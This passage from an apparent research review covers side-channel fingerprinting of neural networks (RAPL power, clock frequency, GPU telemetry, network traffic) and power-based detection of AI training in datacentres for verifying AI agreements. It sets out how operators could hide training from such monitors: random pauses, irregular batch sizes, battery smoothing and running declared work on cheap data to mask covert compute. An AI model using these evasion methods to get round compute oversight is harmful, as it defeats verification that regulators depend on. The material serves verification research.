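The researchers took 1,000 readings a second from RAPL, compared with about 47,000 from the magnetic sensor used by Maia and colleagues. At the lower rate, the boundaries between layers are not visible in the trace. To mark which part of the trace belongs to which layer, the researchers combined a network designed for outlining objects in images with a recurrent network that uses the order of the readings.

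The system was fitted to 50,000 traces from 10,000 architectures, then tested on 5,760 traces from 1,152 others. The recovered layer sequences were 99.75% correct by edit distance, or roughly one correction for every 400 layers. Maia and colleagues' method scored 41% lower in the same setting.

The system also estimates the number of filters in each convolution, which is difficult because there are so many possible values. It uses the fact that the energy trace of a layer grows roughly in line with the amount of arithmetic. In simplified form, a convolution needs

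M = k² × C × F × P

multiplications, where k is the width of a filter, C the number of input channels, F the number of filters and P the number of output pixels. If the trace suggests 116 million multiplications, and the layer has 3-pixel filters, 64 input channels and a 56 × 56 output, F is 116 million ÷ (9 × 64 × 3,136), or about 64. The average F1 score for all layer settings, including this one, was 99.6%.

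The researchers got similar results from the processor's clock frequency, which ordinary users can read even outside a container. The survey *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025) describes another RAPL attack that recovered a network's weights from inside Intel's SGX enclave, a protected area of the processor meant to keep code and data secret.

### Readings open to any user

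NVIDIA's Jetson computers come with a tool that reports memory, CPU and GPU use to any user. In *DNN Model Architecture Fingerprinting Attack on CPU-GPU Edge Devices*, Patwari, Hafiz and colleagues (2022) used it to identify which of eight families of image-recognition networks a Jetson Nano was running. Their classifier was 99% accurate when the same models were in its training data. Using only memory data, it was 98.3% accurate.

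Memory is so informative partly because the Jetson's CPU and GPU share it. On a server, the GPU usually has its own memory, so an observer would need a separate reading for it. The researchers also recorded each program from start to finish, including when it loaded the network. A server that loads a model once and keeps it in memory for weeks would show much less variation. Even on the Jetson, the classifier needed seven or eight seconds of data to reach its full accuracy.

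Malan, Peluso and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling DVFS Side-Channel Attacks for Neural Network Fingerprinting in Edge Inference Services*, used the clock frequency of two small ARM processors to fingerprint neural networks. Linux raises the frequency when a processor is busy and lowers it when it is idle. A constant stream of requests reveals little, because every network keeps the processor at its top speed. The researchers therefore sent the requests themselves and paused after each answer.

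With a 20-millisecond pause between runs, the fastest of the 12 networks takes about 3.6 milliseconds per run on one of the processors at full speed, so the processor is busy 3.6 ÷ 23.6, or 15%, of the time. The slowest takes about 89 milliseconds and keeps the processor busy 82% of the time, so Linux sets a higher frequency. Each recording covered four pause lengths, from 5 to 100 milliseconds, for ten seconds each.

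Averaged over several Linux rules for setting the frequency, the classifier picked the right network 98.7% of the time on a Raspberry Pi 4 and 92.4% on a Jetson TX2. With a rule that updated only every 300 milliseconds, accuracy on the TX2 was 83.5%, although the right network was one of the top two guesses 97.3% of the time. The attacker needs an identical device to collect traces to fit the classifier, a malicious program on the target device (without administrator rights), and permission to send requests. An observer couldn't use this method on a training run, because it has no requests to space out.

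### Power and temperature on a shared datacentre GPU

*Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) tried to identify transformers, the type of network behind current language models, from the power and temperature of the NVIDIA A40 datacentre GPU running them. It took readings seven times a second for two minutes through nvidia-smi, a standard tool that needs no special rights.

The proposed attack would take place on a cloud GPU that several customers share. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature gives each customer separate computing units and memory, but the power and temperature readings still come from sensors on the physical card, so one customer can see the effects of another's work. When the researchers reported this, NVIDIA replied that telemetry should be disabled for security-sensitive uses such as MIG.

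The classifier assigned eight language models to four families with an average accuracy of 89%. Half of the models belong to one family, Google's T5, so always guessing T5 would be right 50% of the time. For eight image-recognition transformers from four companies, average accuracy was 84.75%, compared with 37.5% for always guessing the most common company.

The recordings were unusually uniform because the researchers let the GPU cool to 28°C before each one, so every temperature curve started from the same point and rose gradually. They expect cooling to be unnecessary when a model runs continuously, but the temperature of a GPU in steady use would level off and provide less information. All eight language models have an encoder, which reads the input, and a separate decoder, which generates the output. Most current chatbots have only a decoder, so it isn't clear how well the classifier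 would work on them.

### Timing a program that shares the GPU

An observer can also learn about a network by competing with it for hardware. For the thesis *TEXAS*, Motta (2026) wrote a program that repeatedly fetches data through the GPU's texture units, built for graphics, and times each fetch. The fetches take longer when another program is using the memory system heavily. A companion program times a different route for copying data within the GPU. The two programs take turns to avoid disturbing each other, and a classifier combines their results. Both run from an ordinary user account but must share a physical GPU with the target.

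On an RTX 4070, the classifier sorted workloads into five categories: convolutional networks, transformers, recurrent networks, diffusion models (which generate images) and cryptocurrency mining. Its weighted F1 score, an average that gives common classes more weight, was 0.94. The score was 0.91 on both an RTX 3050 and an RTX 5070, in tests with fewer models and no mining. Motta had to fit a new classifier for each card. Most of the information came from the texture units. In a test without diffusion models, the texture units alone gave a score of 0.93, compared with 0.70 for the copying route.

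These scores may be too high, because Motta split overlapping windows of the recordings 80–20, and neighbouring windows share 94% of their data. Motta recognized this problem and set aside separate runs for a final check, but the 0.94 is a validation score. In a stricter test, the system estimated the number of convolutional layers in DenseNet-121, which was not in its training data. Its average error was about 28 layers out of 120.

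Motta recorded the models during both training and inference, but the classifiers identify only the type of model. The thesis therefore doesn't establish whether a verifier could use the method to detect that a GPU is training.

### Learning phases in network traffic

In federated learning, a server sends a shared model to several devices, each device trains it on local data, and the devices send back their updated weights rather than the data. In *Fingerprinting AI Applications and Phases in Edge-Assisted Distributed Learning and Inference*, Oyaniyi, Mallik and colleagues tried to recognize this process from the timing, size and direction of encrypted messages. The observer needs access to the local network but not to the computers. The test system had one Jetson as the server and two as clients.

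The classifier distinguished learning from inference with 100% accuracy. It then divided learning into four phases (sending out the model, local training, evaluation and returning the weights) with 95.9% accuracy. It recognized local training and the return of the weights almost perfectly, but sometimes confused evaluation with sending out the model, and these two phases each had an F1 score of 0.92.

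The 100% result is hard to interpret because the learning and inference traffic came from different models. The learning traffic came from an image classifier and a model that recognizes human activities, while the inference traffic came from YOLO, which locates objects in pictures. The traffic classifier may have learned only to tell these applications apart. Federated learning also has to send weights over a network that an outsider may be able to watch, whereas a company training a model inside one datacentre would keep most of this traffic on its internal network.

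### Category, family and exact model

The labels in these studies can be a broad category such as "transformer", a family such as ResNet, or an exact model such as ResNet-50. Accuracy usually falls as the label becomes more specific, because models in the same family run mostly the same operations, in different amounts.

On the RTX 4070, Motta's F1 score was 0.94 for the category and 0.89 for four families of transformers. For exact models, it was 0.82 among five members of Google's Gemma family and 0.74 among four DeepSeek and Qwen models. It was only 0.63 both for three versions of DenseNet that differ mainly in depth and for two image generators, where guessing would score about 0.5. But the classifier scored 0.96 at separating two designs of recurrent network, because they use the hardware quite differently.

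An observer who starts with an unknown workload has to classify it correctly at every level. If F1 roughly approximates accuracy and errors are independent, the chance of correctly naming a Gemma model is about 0.94 × 0.89 × 0.82, or 69%.

Classifiers also identify a network's family more reliably than its exact architecture when they are tested on different hardware. O’Brien Weiss and colleagues trained seven types of classifier on one GPU model and tested them on another. The best type identified the exact architecture 72% of the time in one direction and 75% in the other, and the right family 97% of the time in both. The random forest, which had been perfect on a single GPU, identified only 42% and 44% of the exact architectures.

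A family classifier can also identify the family of a model that was not in its training data, unlike a classifier that chooses from a list of exact models. Patwari and colleagues tested theirs on new variants from five of the eight families, such as ResNet-34 when the only ResNets in the training data were ResNet-18, 50 and 152. It identified the correct family 87.2% of the time, compared with 99% for variants in the training data.

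Energon is an exception to the general pattern. Its accuracy was 89% for identifying the model family but 100% for telling the four T5 models apart. The T5 models differ greatly in size, which strongly affects power draw, while models of similar size from different families can draw similar power. The difficulty of assigning a label therefore depends less on how specific the label is than on how much the workloads differ in the signal the observer can read.

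| Study | Candidate set | Device | Access | Result | Did the observed party change its behaviour in this test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O’Brien Weiss and colleagues | 36 exact architectures | Quadro RTX 8000 | Profiler, normally with administrator rights | 100% | No |
| Gao and colleagues | Layer-by-layer reconstruction; 1,152 unseen architectures | x86 CPU | Power readings from inside a container | 99.75% by edit distance | No |
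| Patwari and colleagues | 8 families | Jetson Nano | Ordinary user account | 99% for familiar variants; 87.2% for new variants from 5 families | No |
| Malan and colleagues | 12 exact architectures | Raspberry Pi 4; Jetson TX2 | Program without administrator rights, plus permission to send requests | 98.7%; 92.4% | No |
| Chaudhuri and colleagues | 4 language model families; 4 vision model families | A40 | Ordinary user account | 89%; 84.75% | No |
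| Motta | 4 or 5 categories; exact models within families | RTX 3050, 4070 and 5070 | Ordinary user account on the same GPU | F1 0.91–0.94 for categories; 0.63–0.82 for exact models on the RTX 4070 | No |
| Oyaniyi and colleagues | Learning or inference; 4 learning phases | Three Jetson computers | Local network traffic | 100%; 95.9% | No |

Greater access generally helps, but the table can't show by how much because the studies also used different candidate sets and devices. An ordinary account was enough for 99% accuracy among eight families on a Jetson that ran one program at a time. The comparison within EZClone is more reliable because only the available readings changed.

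### Background work and modified networks

None of the main tests involved an operator trying to hide a workload, but some researchers changed the conditions. Patwari and colleagues ran a background program that repeatedly encrypted and decrypted data. Accuracy for familiar variants fell from 99% to 86.4% when the program worked on 10 megabytes at a time, 42.6% at 50 megabytes and 16.9% at 100 megabytes. Random guessing among the eight families would be right 12.5% of the time. They note that such a demanding program would also slow the neural network considerably.

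Ordinary changes in how a network is used can also cause errors. When the same researchers gave their networks smaller images and reduced the final layer to ten outputs, the classifier identified familiar variants with 71.7% accuracy. It never recognized AlexNet, although AlexNet was in its training data.

Chaudhuri and colleagues found that background work reduced accuracy much less. With a matrix multiplication program running alongside the transformer, average accuracy for the language model family was 89.25%, about the same as without it, and it fell only slightly with three or four programs. The two results aren't directly comparable because Patwari and colleagues fitted their classifier only to clean traces, whereas Chaudhuri and colleagues don't say whether they made the test easier by refitting theirs to traces with background work.

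O'Brien Weiss and colleagues tested networks after pruning, which removes the least important weights. Two types of classifier still identified all 36 architectures with half of the weights removed. But PyTorch sets pruned weights to zero and multiplies by them anyway, so the GPU does almost the same work as before. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether the classifiers would still work if an operator changed the computation itself.

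An operator could also block the observer's access to the readings. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* describes proposals to restrict nvidia-smi, limit how often users can query it, or add noise to the power draw. A cloud customer usually can't change these settings on the host machine, but the operator of a datacentre under inspection could. A verifier relying on software readings would therefore need a guaranteed right to collect them.

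## Recordings and simulations of shared clusters and datacentres

A verifier who can't rely on a machine's own readings can put a meter on the cable that feeds a rack or a building. The meter records the combined power draw of hundreds or thousands of chips and everything else on the same supply. Researchers have used real recordings to recognize jobs on supercomputers. The most detailed evidence on detecting AI training at the level of a whole building comes from a simulation.

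### What a meter on the building can still pick up

A site's total power draw is the sum of its machines' draws, so each machine accounts for a smaller share as the site grows. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, puts the draw of 10,000 H100-class GPUs at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 8 kilowatts per eight-GPU server. If one server's power drops by 30%, the site's total falls by 2.4 kilowatts, or 0.024%.

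Ordinary variation in the other servers can easily hide a change of that size. Suppose, for illustration, that the power draw of each of the 1,250 servers fluctuates independently by about 0.8 kilowatts. Independent fluctuations partly cancel, so their combined size grows only with the square root of the number of servers. The combined fluctuation is 0.8 × √1,250, or about 28 kilowatts, which is 12 times the change from the one server.

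A training run that spans many servers is easier to see because the servers wait for each other in every step, so their drops in power coincide and add up in full. A run on 12 servers would change the total by 29 kilowatts, about as much as the whole background, and a run on 1,000 servers would change it by 2.4 megawatts. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* reports that datacentre and grid operators already treat such swings as an engineering problem.

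The most useful clue also changes with scale. On a single GPU, Gargiulo and Kulp expected the optimizer update to stand out most. At a building's meter, the clue is the low-power phase when GPUs exchange gradients, which doesn't occur when a GPU trains alone. On one A100 drawing about 370 watts, power varied by only about 0.4% with the rhythm of the training steps. In large runs, power drops by about 30% during the exchange, according to published measurements.

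Power supplies and meters smooth out fast changes. A meter that reports the average over τ seconds reduces a rhythm of f cycles per second to a fraction

|sin(πfτ) ÷ (πfτ)|

of its true size. If a run completes one step a second, a half-second average keeps 64% of the swing. A one-second average removes it, because every reading covers exactly one step. The meter also has to take at least two readings per cycle. At one reading a second, a rhythm of 0.9 cycles per second is indistinguishable from one of 0.1 cycles per second.

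A meter that inspectors could add to an existing building might take about 10 readings a second, a millionth as many as Gargiulo and Kulp's probe. It would miss the detail of a 50-millisecond optimizer update, but could still detect steps that repeat about once a second.

The size of a site's electrical load isn't enough to identify its purpose. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate that 335 to 1,325 datacentres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, and US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts. Smelters, chemical plants and large hospitals also draw power continuously. A verifier therefore has to know which building to watch, and then look at how its power draw changes over time.

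### Recognizing jobs on supercomputers

Supercomputer operators want to know what their users are running, partly to prevent abuse. In 2014, researchers mined cryptocurrency on a US National Science Foundation machine. Copos and Peisert (2020), in *Catch Me If You Can*, tried to identify programs from the current drawn by a rack of 36 nodes (individual computers) at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. A single sensor measured the whole rack's current 120 times a second.

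Copos and Peisert ran 12 scientific benchmarks, rather than neural networks, 50 times each on nodes with ordinary processors. Ten of the benchmarks ran for long enough to classify. Copos and Peisert cut the recordings into two-second windows and fitted a random forest to groups of four windows.

With one program running at a time, the results varied widely by program. Precision and recall were both 100% for three programs that drew a lot of power. For CG, which solves systems of equations, recall was 3%. For IS, which sorts whole numbers, recall was 100% but precision was 17%, because the classifier also labelled parts of most other programs as IS. The average F1 score over the ten programs was 0.73.

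A rack normally runs several jobs at once. Copos and Peisert simulated this by adding recordings together, and average accuracy fell as they added more. One heavy program, MINIFE, still had precision and recall of about 93% when combined with ten others. Adding recordings is a reasonable approximation because the scheduler gives each node to only one program. But each recording includes the idle power of the whole rack, so the sum counts that power several times. The sum also omits any slowdown from jobs competing for the network.

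Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues (2021), in *Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures*, got better results with a simpler target. They ran six programs from one benchmark family on one IBM server, one at a time for about five minutes each, and took 200 readings a second at the wall socket. They trained a classifier on four runs of each program and tested it on two others.

Macro-F1 was 98% when every run of a program used the same settings. It was 85% in a second test, which used another implementation of the programs and varied the number of parallel processes. IS was again one of the two hardest programs to recognize. Köhler and colleagues left programs running simultaneously for future work, and they warn that the power drawn by programs sharing one machine may not equal the sum of what they draw separately.

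Karimi, Sattar and colleagues (2024), in *Power Profile Monitoring and Tracking Evolution of System-Wide HPC Workloads*, analysed a year of jobs on Summit, a US supercomputer with more than 4,600 nodes. Sensors recorded each node's power every second, and the researchers averaged the readings over ten seconds and over all the nodes that a job used. They knew from the scheduler's log which nodes each job used, whereas a verifier with only the building's total power would have to separate one job from another.

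These jobs had no labels describing their power behaviour. An algorithm sorted about 200,000 power traces into groups with similar shapes, and the researchers kept 119 groups containing about 60,000 jobs. The classifier they then fitted to predict a job's group was 93% accurate with 17 groups and 86% accurate with all 119. A second version, which could also label a job "unknown", identified jobs from outside the known groups with more than 85% accuracy.

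The classifier therefore learned to reproduce groups that were themselves derived from the power data. This is useful for planning cooling and electricity, but it doesn't establish what program a job was running. Machine learning and aerodynamics jobs both fell mostly into the high-power, compute-heavy groups. Averaging power over ten seconds also removes nearly all of the rhythm of a job that runs one training step a second. The researchers discarded the other 140,000 or so jobs, which belonged to small or mixed groups or to no group and would probably be harder to classify.

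*Minos* (2026) also groups workloads by their behaviour, in this case 18 GPU programs. It does this to predict how much power a program will draw, with an average error of 4%. Predicting a known program's power is a different task from identifying which program produced a trace, and many programs can draw similar power.

### Classifying neural networks from cluster logs

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, ran training jobs on a working cluster at MIT with 224 GPU nodes, each holding two NVIDIA V100s. They labelled 3,430 of the jobs by hand with the name of the neural network. The 26 classes include several sizes of image-recognition networks such as VGG and ResNet, two language models from the BERT family, and four networks for graph data.

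The logs contain seven readings for each GPU: two for utilization, two for memory, two for temperature and one for power. The researchers took 60 seconds from each recording, at about nine samples a second. They reduced each recording to 28 numbers, which describe how much each reading varies and how each pair of readings varies together.

A random forest using these 28 numbers identified the right class 93.0% of the time when the 60 seconds came from the middle of the job. No class accounts for much more than 7% of the jobs, so guessing would be right far less often. Accuracy was 90–91% for minutes chosen at random. It fell to 81.8% for the first minute, where no other method exceeded 83.2%. Tang and colleagues suggest that jobs resemble each other at the start because they are all loading and preparing data.

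Performance on new jobs may be lower than 93.0%. The 3,430 jobs produced more than 17,000 GPU recordings because many jobs used several GPUs, and GPUs in one training job do nearly the same work at the same time. The researchers split the recordings 80–20 but don't say whether they kept recordings from the same job on the same side of the split.

| Study | What the researchers recorded | Classes | Result |
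|---|---|---|---|
| Copos and Peisert | Current of a 36-node rack, 120 readings a second | 10 scientific programs | Average F1 of 0.73 with one program at a time |
| Köhler and colleagues | Power of one server at the wall, 200 readings a second | 6 scientific programs | Macro-F1 of 98%, or 85% with varying numbers of processes |
| Karimi and colleagues | Power of each job's nodes, averaged over 10 seconds | 17 to 119 groups of similar traces | 93% to 86% accuracy |
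| Tang and colleagues | Seven readings from each GPU, about 9 samples a second | 26 neural networks, all in training | 93.0% accuracy |

None of the four studies tested a case where the operator was hiding a job, and none compared training with inference. Only the rack and single-server results show what an external power meter can identify without other information from the machines.

### A simulated datacentre

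Detailed power recordings of whole AI datacentres are mostly proprietary, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested a training detector on simulated recordings in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. They took their model of training from Ko and Zhu, who had built it to study how AI affects the electricity grid. In their model, a high-power computing phase takes up 55–80% of each training step, and power then falls by about 30% while the GPUs communicate. A run completes 0.5–1.5 steps a second, and step length varies randomly by about 10%.

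The researchers added a slow drift in the rhythm. Every step has to wait for the slowest GPU, so an overheating chip or a congested network link can slow a whole run for tens of seconds to hours.

Ko and Zhu had no model of inference, so the researchers built one. It has a steady load at half of peak power, random fluctuations for decode, and short pulses at random times for prefill. They made the fluctuations large, at 40% of peak power, so that inference would be hard to tell from training. But they assumed that the fluctuations have no regular rhythm, and the detector depends on that assumption.

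In the simulated site, one main workload gets 90% of peak power. Four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs share the other 10%. The detector has to classify the main workload as training or inference. The verifier owns the meter, which takes 20 readings a second in the standard setup and adds random noise of about 0.5%.

### Following a drifting rhythm

A training run adds a peak to the power spectrum at its step frequency. If the frequency drifts, the peak moves, and a test that looks for one fixed frequency over several minutes can miss it. The detector therefore divides a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame it measures the strength of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. It then looks for a path through the frames that stays on strong frequencies without jumping about. The best path is the one that maximizes

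V = (1 ÷ N) × [Σ L(kⱼ, j) − Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁|]

where N is the number of frames and kⱼ is the position of the chosen frequency in frame j, counting from the lowest. L is the natural logarithm of that frequency's strength divided by the median strength in the frame. Each move to a neighbouring frequency costs one point. The Viterbi algorithm, a standard method for finding the best sequence, finds this path without trying every possibility.

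Suppose the frequencies on a path have an average L of 1.2, which corresponds to about 3.3 times the median strength, and the path moves five places in total. Its score is (36 × 1.2 − 5) ÷ 36, or 1.06. The detector would flag this recording because the score is above the researchers' threshold of about 0.91, which gives a false-positive rate of 1% on simulated inference sites.

It detected all 200 simulated training runs under moderate drift and 96% under extreme drift. The better of two fixed-frequency tests detected 98% of runs with no drift, but only 59% with a typical drift of 0.1 cycles per second and 23% with a drift of 0.4.

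These results depend on the meter. Detection stayed above about 90% as long as the meter took at least two readings a second and averaged each over no more than half a second. It fell to 33% at one reading a second, and to 32% with a one-second average. Many meters also filter out frequencies they sample too slowly to measure, and a meter with a sharp filter of this kind would need about 3.4 readings a second. Equipment between the GPUs and the meter can also weaken the signal. When it removed at least 90% of the swing near the middle of the frequency range, detection fell to 45–63%.

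### Watching for a whole day

A false-positive rate of 1% sounds low, but a day contains 288 five-minute recordings, so a site that only serves users would set off about three false alarms a day. The researchers therefore combined the recordings. For each one they calculated p, the share of inference recordings that score at least as high. They multiplied together the values of

1 ÷ (2√p)

and flagged the site only if the running product exceeded 1,000.

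A typical inference recording has a p of 0.5 and multiplies the product by 0.71, so the product normally shrinks. A recording that scores higher than all 5,000 reference recordings has a p of 1 ÷ 5,001 and multiplies the product by about 35. Two such recordings at the start trigger the alarm. In 2,000 simulated days of inference, the method produced three false alarms.

### What hiding the rhythm costs

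The researchers then gave the operator full knowledge of the detector, including its threshold, and tried eight ways of disguising a run. These included adding random pauses, letting the rhythm drift, smoothing the changes in power, and mixing the run with other work. The detector still caught at least 95% of runs in 43 of the 46 combinations of method and strength. With random pauses, it missed at most 24% of the five-minute recordings, and at that setting training took 2.6 times as long per token.

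The most effective disguise was to vary the amount of work in each step. An operator can do this with gradient accumulation, by changing the number of small batches per update, without leaving the GPUs idle. The simulated run normally used 8 small batches per update, but in the most extreme setting about one step in ten used 64 or more. That setting hid 55% of recordings with no loss of speed.

It does make learning less efficient, because large batches bring diminishing returns. A standard formula puts the progress from one update at

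B ÷ (B + B_noise)

of the most that one update could achieve, where B is the batch size and B_noise depends on the model and data. In the researchers' test runs, B_noise was about 14 small batches. An update from 8 of them then achieves 36% of the maximum, and an update from 64 achieves 82%. The operator uses eight times as much data for 2.3 times the progress.

The researchers measured the extra computation by training a small language model with 30 million weights. The extreme setting needed 267% more computation to reach the same loss. Another version, which kept the average at 8 small batches per update, hid 73% of recordings and needed 93% more computation, or 81% more after the researchers tuned the training settings.

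Neither disguise was reliable over a full day. Within six hours, the day-long test flagged every run that used the first disguise. Within 24 hours, it flagged 87% of runs that used the second, and most of the remaining 13% would have gone undetected however long the test ran. A run's chance of avoiding detection depended heavily on its normal rhythm, which an operator who knows the detector could choose.

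How much irregular batches reduce learning efficiency is less certain than the detection figures, because the test model was tiny by current standards. Under the formula, the reduction is smaller when B_noise is large compared with the normal batch. An operator training a much larger model might therefore lose less efficiency, or could start from a smaller batch.

### What the simulation leaves open

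The detector responds to a regular rhythm, which workloads other than training can also have. The researchers tested five such loads with three classifiers that used the path score and other features of the trace. All three classifiers flagged each load as training in at least 97% of recordings. One load performed every step of training and then discarded the update. The others were a repeating non-AI program, a gradient calculation without an update, a GPU's own power controller, and a server receiving requests at regular intervals.

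The last of these could be a serious problem at an honest site, because Wang and colleagues recorded regular rhythms from real inference servers. The simulated inference has no such rhythms, so the simulation's 1% false-positive rate may be too low for some real servers. Serving many independent groups of users would help, since their rhythms would partly cancel. The researchers recommend setting the threshold from recordings of the site while it is known to be free of training, but someone would first have to establish that no training is running there.

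The simulation also provides little evidence about a small training run at a site that mostly serves users. The disguise that reduced the main run's share of power, to as little as 20%, gave the rest to other training and fine-tuning runs, which have their own rhythms. In a separate test, the classifiers detected every run that shared the meter equally with unrelated work, but smaller shares alongside such work remain untested.

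An operator could also install batteries or other storage that charges during the low-power phase and discharges during the high-power phase. With enough capacity, this would flatten the load without slowing training. Some sites may install storage anyway to protect the grid. The verifier could then place a meter between the storage and the GPUs, or on the storage itself, since its charging would follow the same cycle. The simulation doesn't cover storage, or training that runs outside the frequency range or without synchronized steps.

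### Estimating how much computation a site has hidden

A detector of rhythms can't determine the size of a run, which matters if an agreement allows small training runs but not large ones. Total energy seems a natural measure, since every operation uses some. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much undeclared work an operator could do without raising the energy reading above what the declared work might explain. They describe a chip's power as

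P = r × F + P₀

where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy per operation and P₀ is the overhead, such as idle power. The meter gives only P. If 300 watts go into computation, that could be 150 trillion operations a second at 2 picojoules each (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule), or 300 trillion at 1 picojoule each.

The researchers measured 60 combinations of number format, data and memory placement on an NVIDIA A100, and the energy per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules. Number format had the largest effect, changing the energy by a factor of about 13.5. The values being multiplied changed it by a factor of 1.9, since multiplying by zero flips fewer transistors, and memory placement changed it by 4%.

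An operator can exploit this by running the declared work with cheap data. The verifier has to allow for expensive data, and the operator can spend the difference on hidden work. The amount is limited by the spare energy and also by the time left on the chip. Kimpson and colleagues express the limit as

β = min[h × (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_hidden + ΔP₀ ÷ (r_hidden × F_max), (1 − h) × γ]

β is the largest amount of hidden work consistent with the meter's readings, as a share of what the chip could do at full speed in the declared number format. The declared work takes up a share h of that capacity and uses between r_low and r_high of energy per operation. The hidden work that needs the least energy uses r_hidden per operation. ΔP₀ is the uncertainty in the overhead power, F_max is the chip's peak speed, and γ is how much faster the hidden work's number format runs than the declared one.

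The researchers assumed that the verifier can confirm that the declared work ran and that it used a 16-bit format. The declared work then uses between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation. The hidden work uses 8-bit integers, which the A100 can process twice as fast, at 0.51 picojoules per operation. The power overhead is uncertain by 41.2 watts, and the peak 16-bit speed is 312 trillion operations a second. If h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, the first limit is 2.14h + 0.26 and the second is 2 × (1 − h). The two limits are equal when h is 42%, where β is 1.16.

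At that point, the meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's full 16-bit capacity. This is a worst case, because it assumes the operator can achieve the lowest-energy declared work, the lowest overhead and the lowest-energy hidden work all at once. The 0.51 picojoules figure also comes from multiplying zeros, which is useless work. In an actual attack on a second A100, the researchers matched the energy of an honest run while hiding work equal to up to 41% of capacity. Under the study's assumptions, the true limit for this chip is therefore between 41% and 116% of capacity.

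More information lowers the limit considerably. Each row here keeps the conditions in the rows above it:

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Largest hidden share of capacity |
|---|---|
| The declared work ran in its declared number format | 1.16 |
| Rerunning the declared work at the same clock speed gives its energy cost | 0.34 |
| The hidden work costs at least as much as two measured pieces of a language model | 0.071 |
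| The chip stayed warm and loaded throughout, which narrows the overhead | 0.059 |

The step to 0.34 is the hardest to achieve in practice because the verifier must know the clock speed, which also determines the voltage, and the researchers know of no trustworthy way to find it that is ready to use. Without the clock speed, rerunning the work leaves the limit at about 1. The next step relies on an assumption about work that the verifier can't see. A weaker assumption, that the hidden work uses a 16-bit format because 8-bit integers are poorly suited to training a frontier model, lowers the original limit from 1.16 to 0.66.

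At peak speed, 10,000 A100s could perform about 2.7 × 10²³ operations a day. If the single-chip limits applied to all of them, hidden work could reach the former US reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about ten months at the 1.16 limit, or in about 17 years at the 0.059 limit. Kimpson and colleagues give no such figure for a site, because an operator could choose how to divide the declared work among thousands of chips. A building's meter would also measure cooling and power-supply losses, making the overhead more uncertain than it was on one A100.

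## Training versus inference from the GPU's own telemetry

NVML telemetry covers each GPU separately, unlike a building's meter. In a study published in June 2026, Rahman and Tajdari used this telemetry to determine whether a GPU was training a network, then tried for five rounds to defeat their own classifier. Later papers often quote the results but sometimes attribute a figure to the wrong test.

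### The recordings

Rahman and Tajdari collected 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop RTX 4050 with 6 GB of memory to the B200, a datacentre chip with 192 GB. Some runs used up to eight GPUs in one machine. Software read the nine signals described earlier about once a second.

| Kind of work | Runs | What it included |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 446 | Image classifiers, small language models, LoRA, and models of 7–70 billion weights split across GPUs |
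| Disguised training | 421 | Training programs altered to look like something else |
| Inference | 352 | 264 runs of language models; the rest classified images, transcribed speech or generated pictures |
| Other work | 185 | Scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering, idling |

The recordings total about 117 GPU-hours, an average of five minutes of GPU time per run, so they are short samples of training rather than complete training runs. Different parts of the paper imply 149, 152 or 162 distinct workloads, which works out to roughly nine runs per workload.

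Rahman and Tajdari say they didn't test inference for many users at once, although a site that has declared that it runs inference would probably spend most of its time doing this.

### From readings to a decision

The researchers cut each recording into overlapping windows and turned each window into 166 numbers, or features. Ordinary statistics, such as the average, maximum and spread, make up 117 of these, with 13 for each of the nine signals. Another 15 measure autocorrelation, which is how closely the readings for utilization, power and memory resemble those from 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 seconds earlier. The other 34 include the ratio of power to utilization, the growth in memory use and the share of time spent idle.

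A random forest then classifies the window as training or not. It was 98.2% accurate with 30-second windows. Logistic regression, which adds up the features with fixed weights, reached only 89.8%, so what one feature indicates must depend on the values of others.

Window length made little difference to accuracy, which was 98.15% with five-second windows and 98.2–99.0% with windows of 15 seconds or more. A five-second window contains only about five readings of each signal, too few to capture a training step that repeats once a second or an optimizer update that lasts 50 milliseconds. The classifier probably relies instead on the general level of the readings and how they vary from one second to the next.

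Rahman and Tajdari also tested whether arithmetic intensity alone could identify training, which usually falls within a certain range. On an H100, 101 of 286 difficult non-training cases (35%) fell in the same range, and prefill in some language models matched training almost exactly. A classifier therefore needs to use changes in the readings over time as well as arithmetic intensity.

The proposed classifier for practical use runs two random forests in sequence. The first uses every feature to separate neural networks from other work. The second separates training from inference without using the absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed. This keeps it from learning chip-specific levels and prevents an operator from passing training off as inference just by copying an inference server's levels. The 98.2% figure comes from a comparison that used all 166 features.

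### Which runs the 98.2% includes

The 98.2% comes from five-fold cross-validation on recordings from all nine GPU models together, which also gave a recall of 98.9% and a false-positive rate of 3.06%. Rahman and Tajdari kept all the windows from one run in the same fold but assigned runs to folds at random, so a workload with nine runs would almost always have some in the fitting data and some in the test data. The result therefore mainly shows how well the classifier recognizes new runs of workloads already in the fitting data.

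The paper presents the 98.9% recall as a baseline without adversaries, but a footnote shows that the pooled test covers 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, leaving out only the eight with fewer than five readings. Since 421 of the 1,404 runs were disguised training, at least 413 of these must be in the test. The recall is therefore for open and disguised training combined, and the fitting data usually included other runs with the same disguises.

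A classifier fitted only to undisguised workloads, with one workload left out at a time, was 97.6% accurate on the omitted workload. Rahman and Tajdari also report 100% accuracy on new undisguised runs when the fitting data covers all nine GPU models. The 100% figure is hard to reconcile with a false-positive rate of 3.06%, because none of the inference or other permitted work was disguised. The 100% may be measured over whole runs and the 3.06% over individual windows, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

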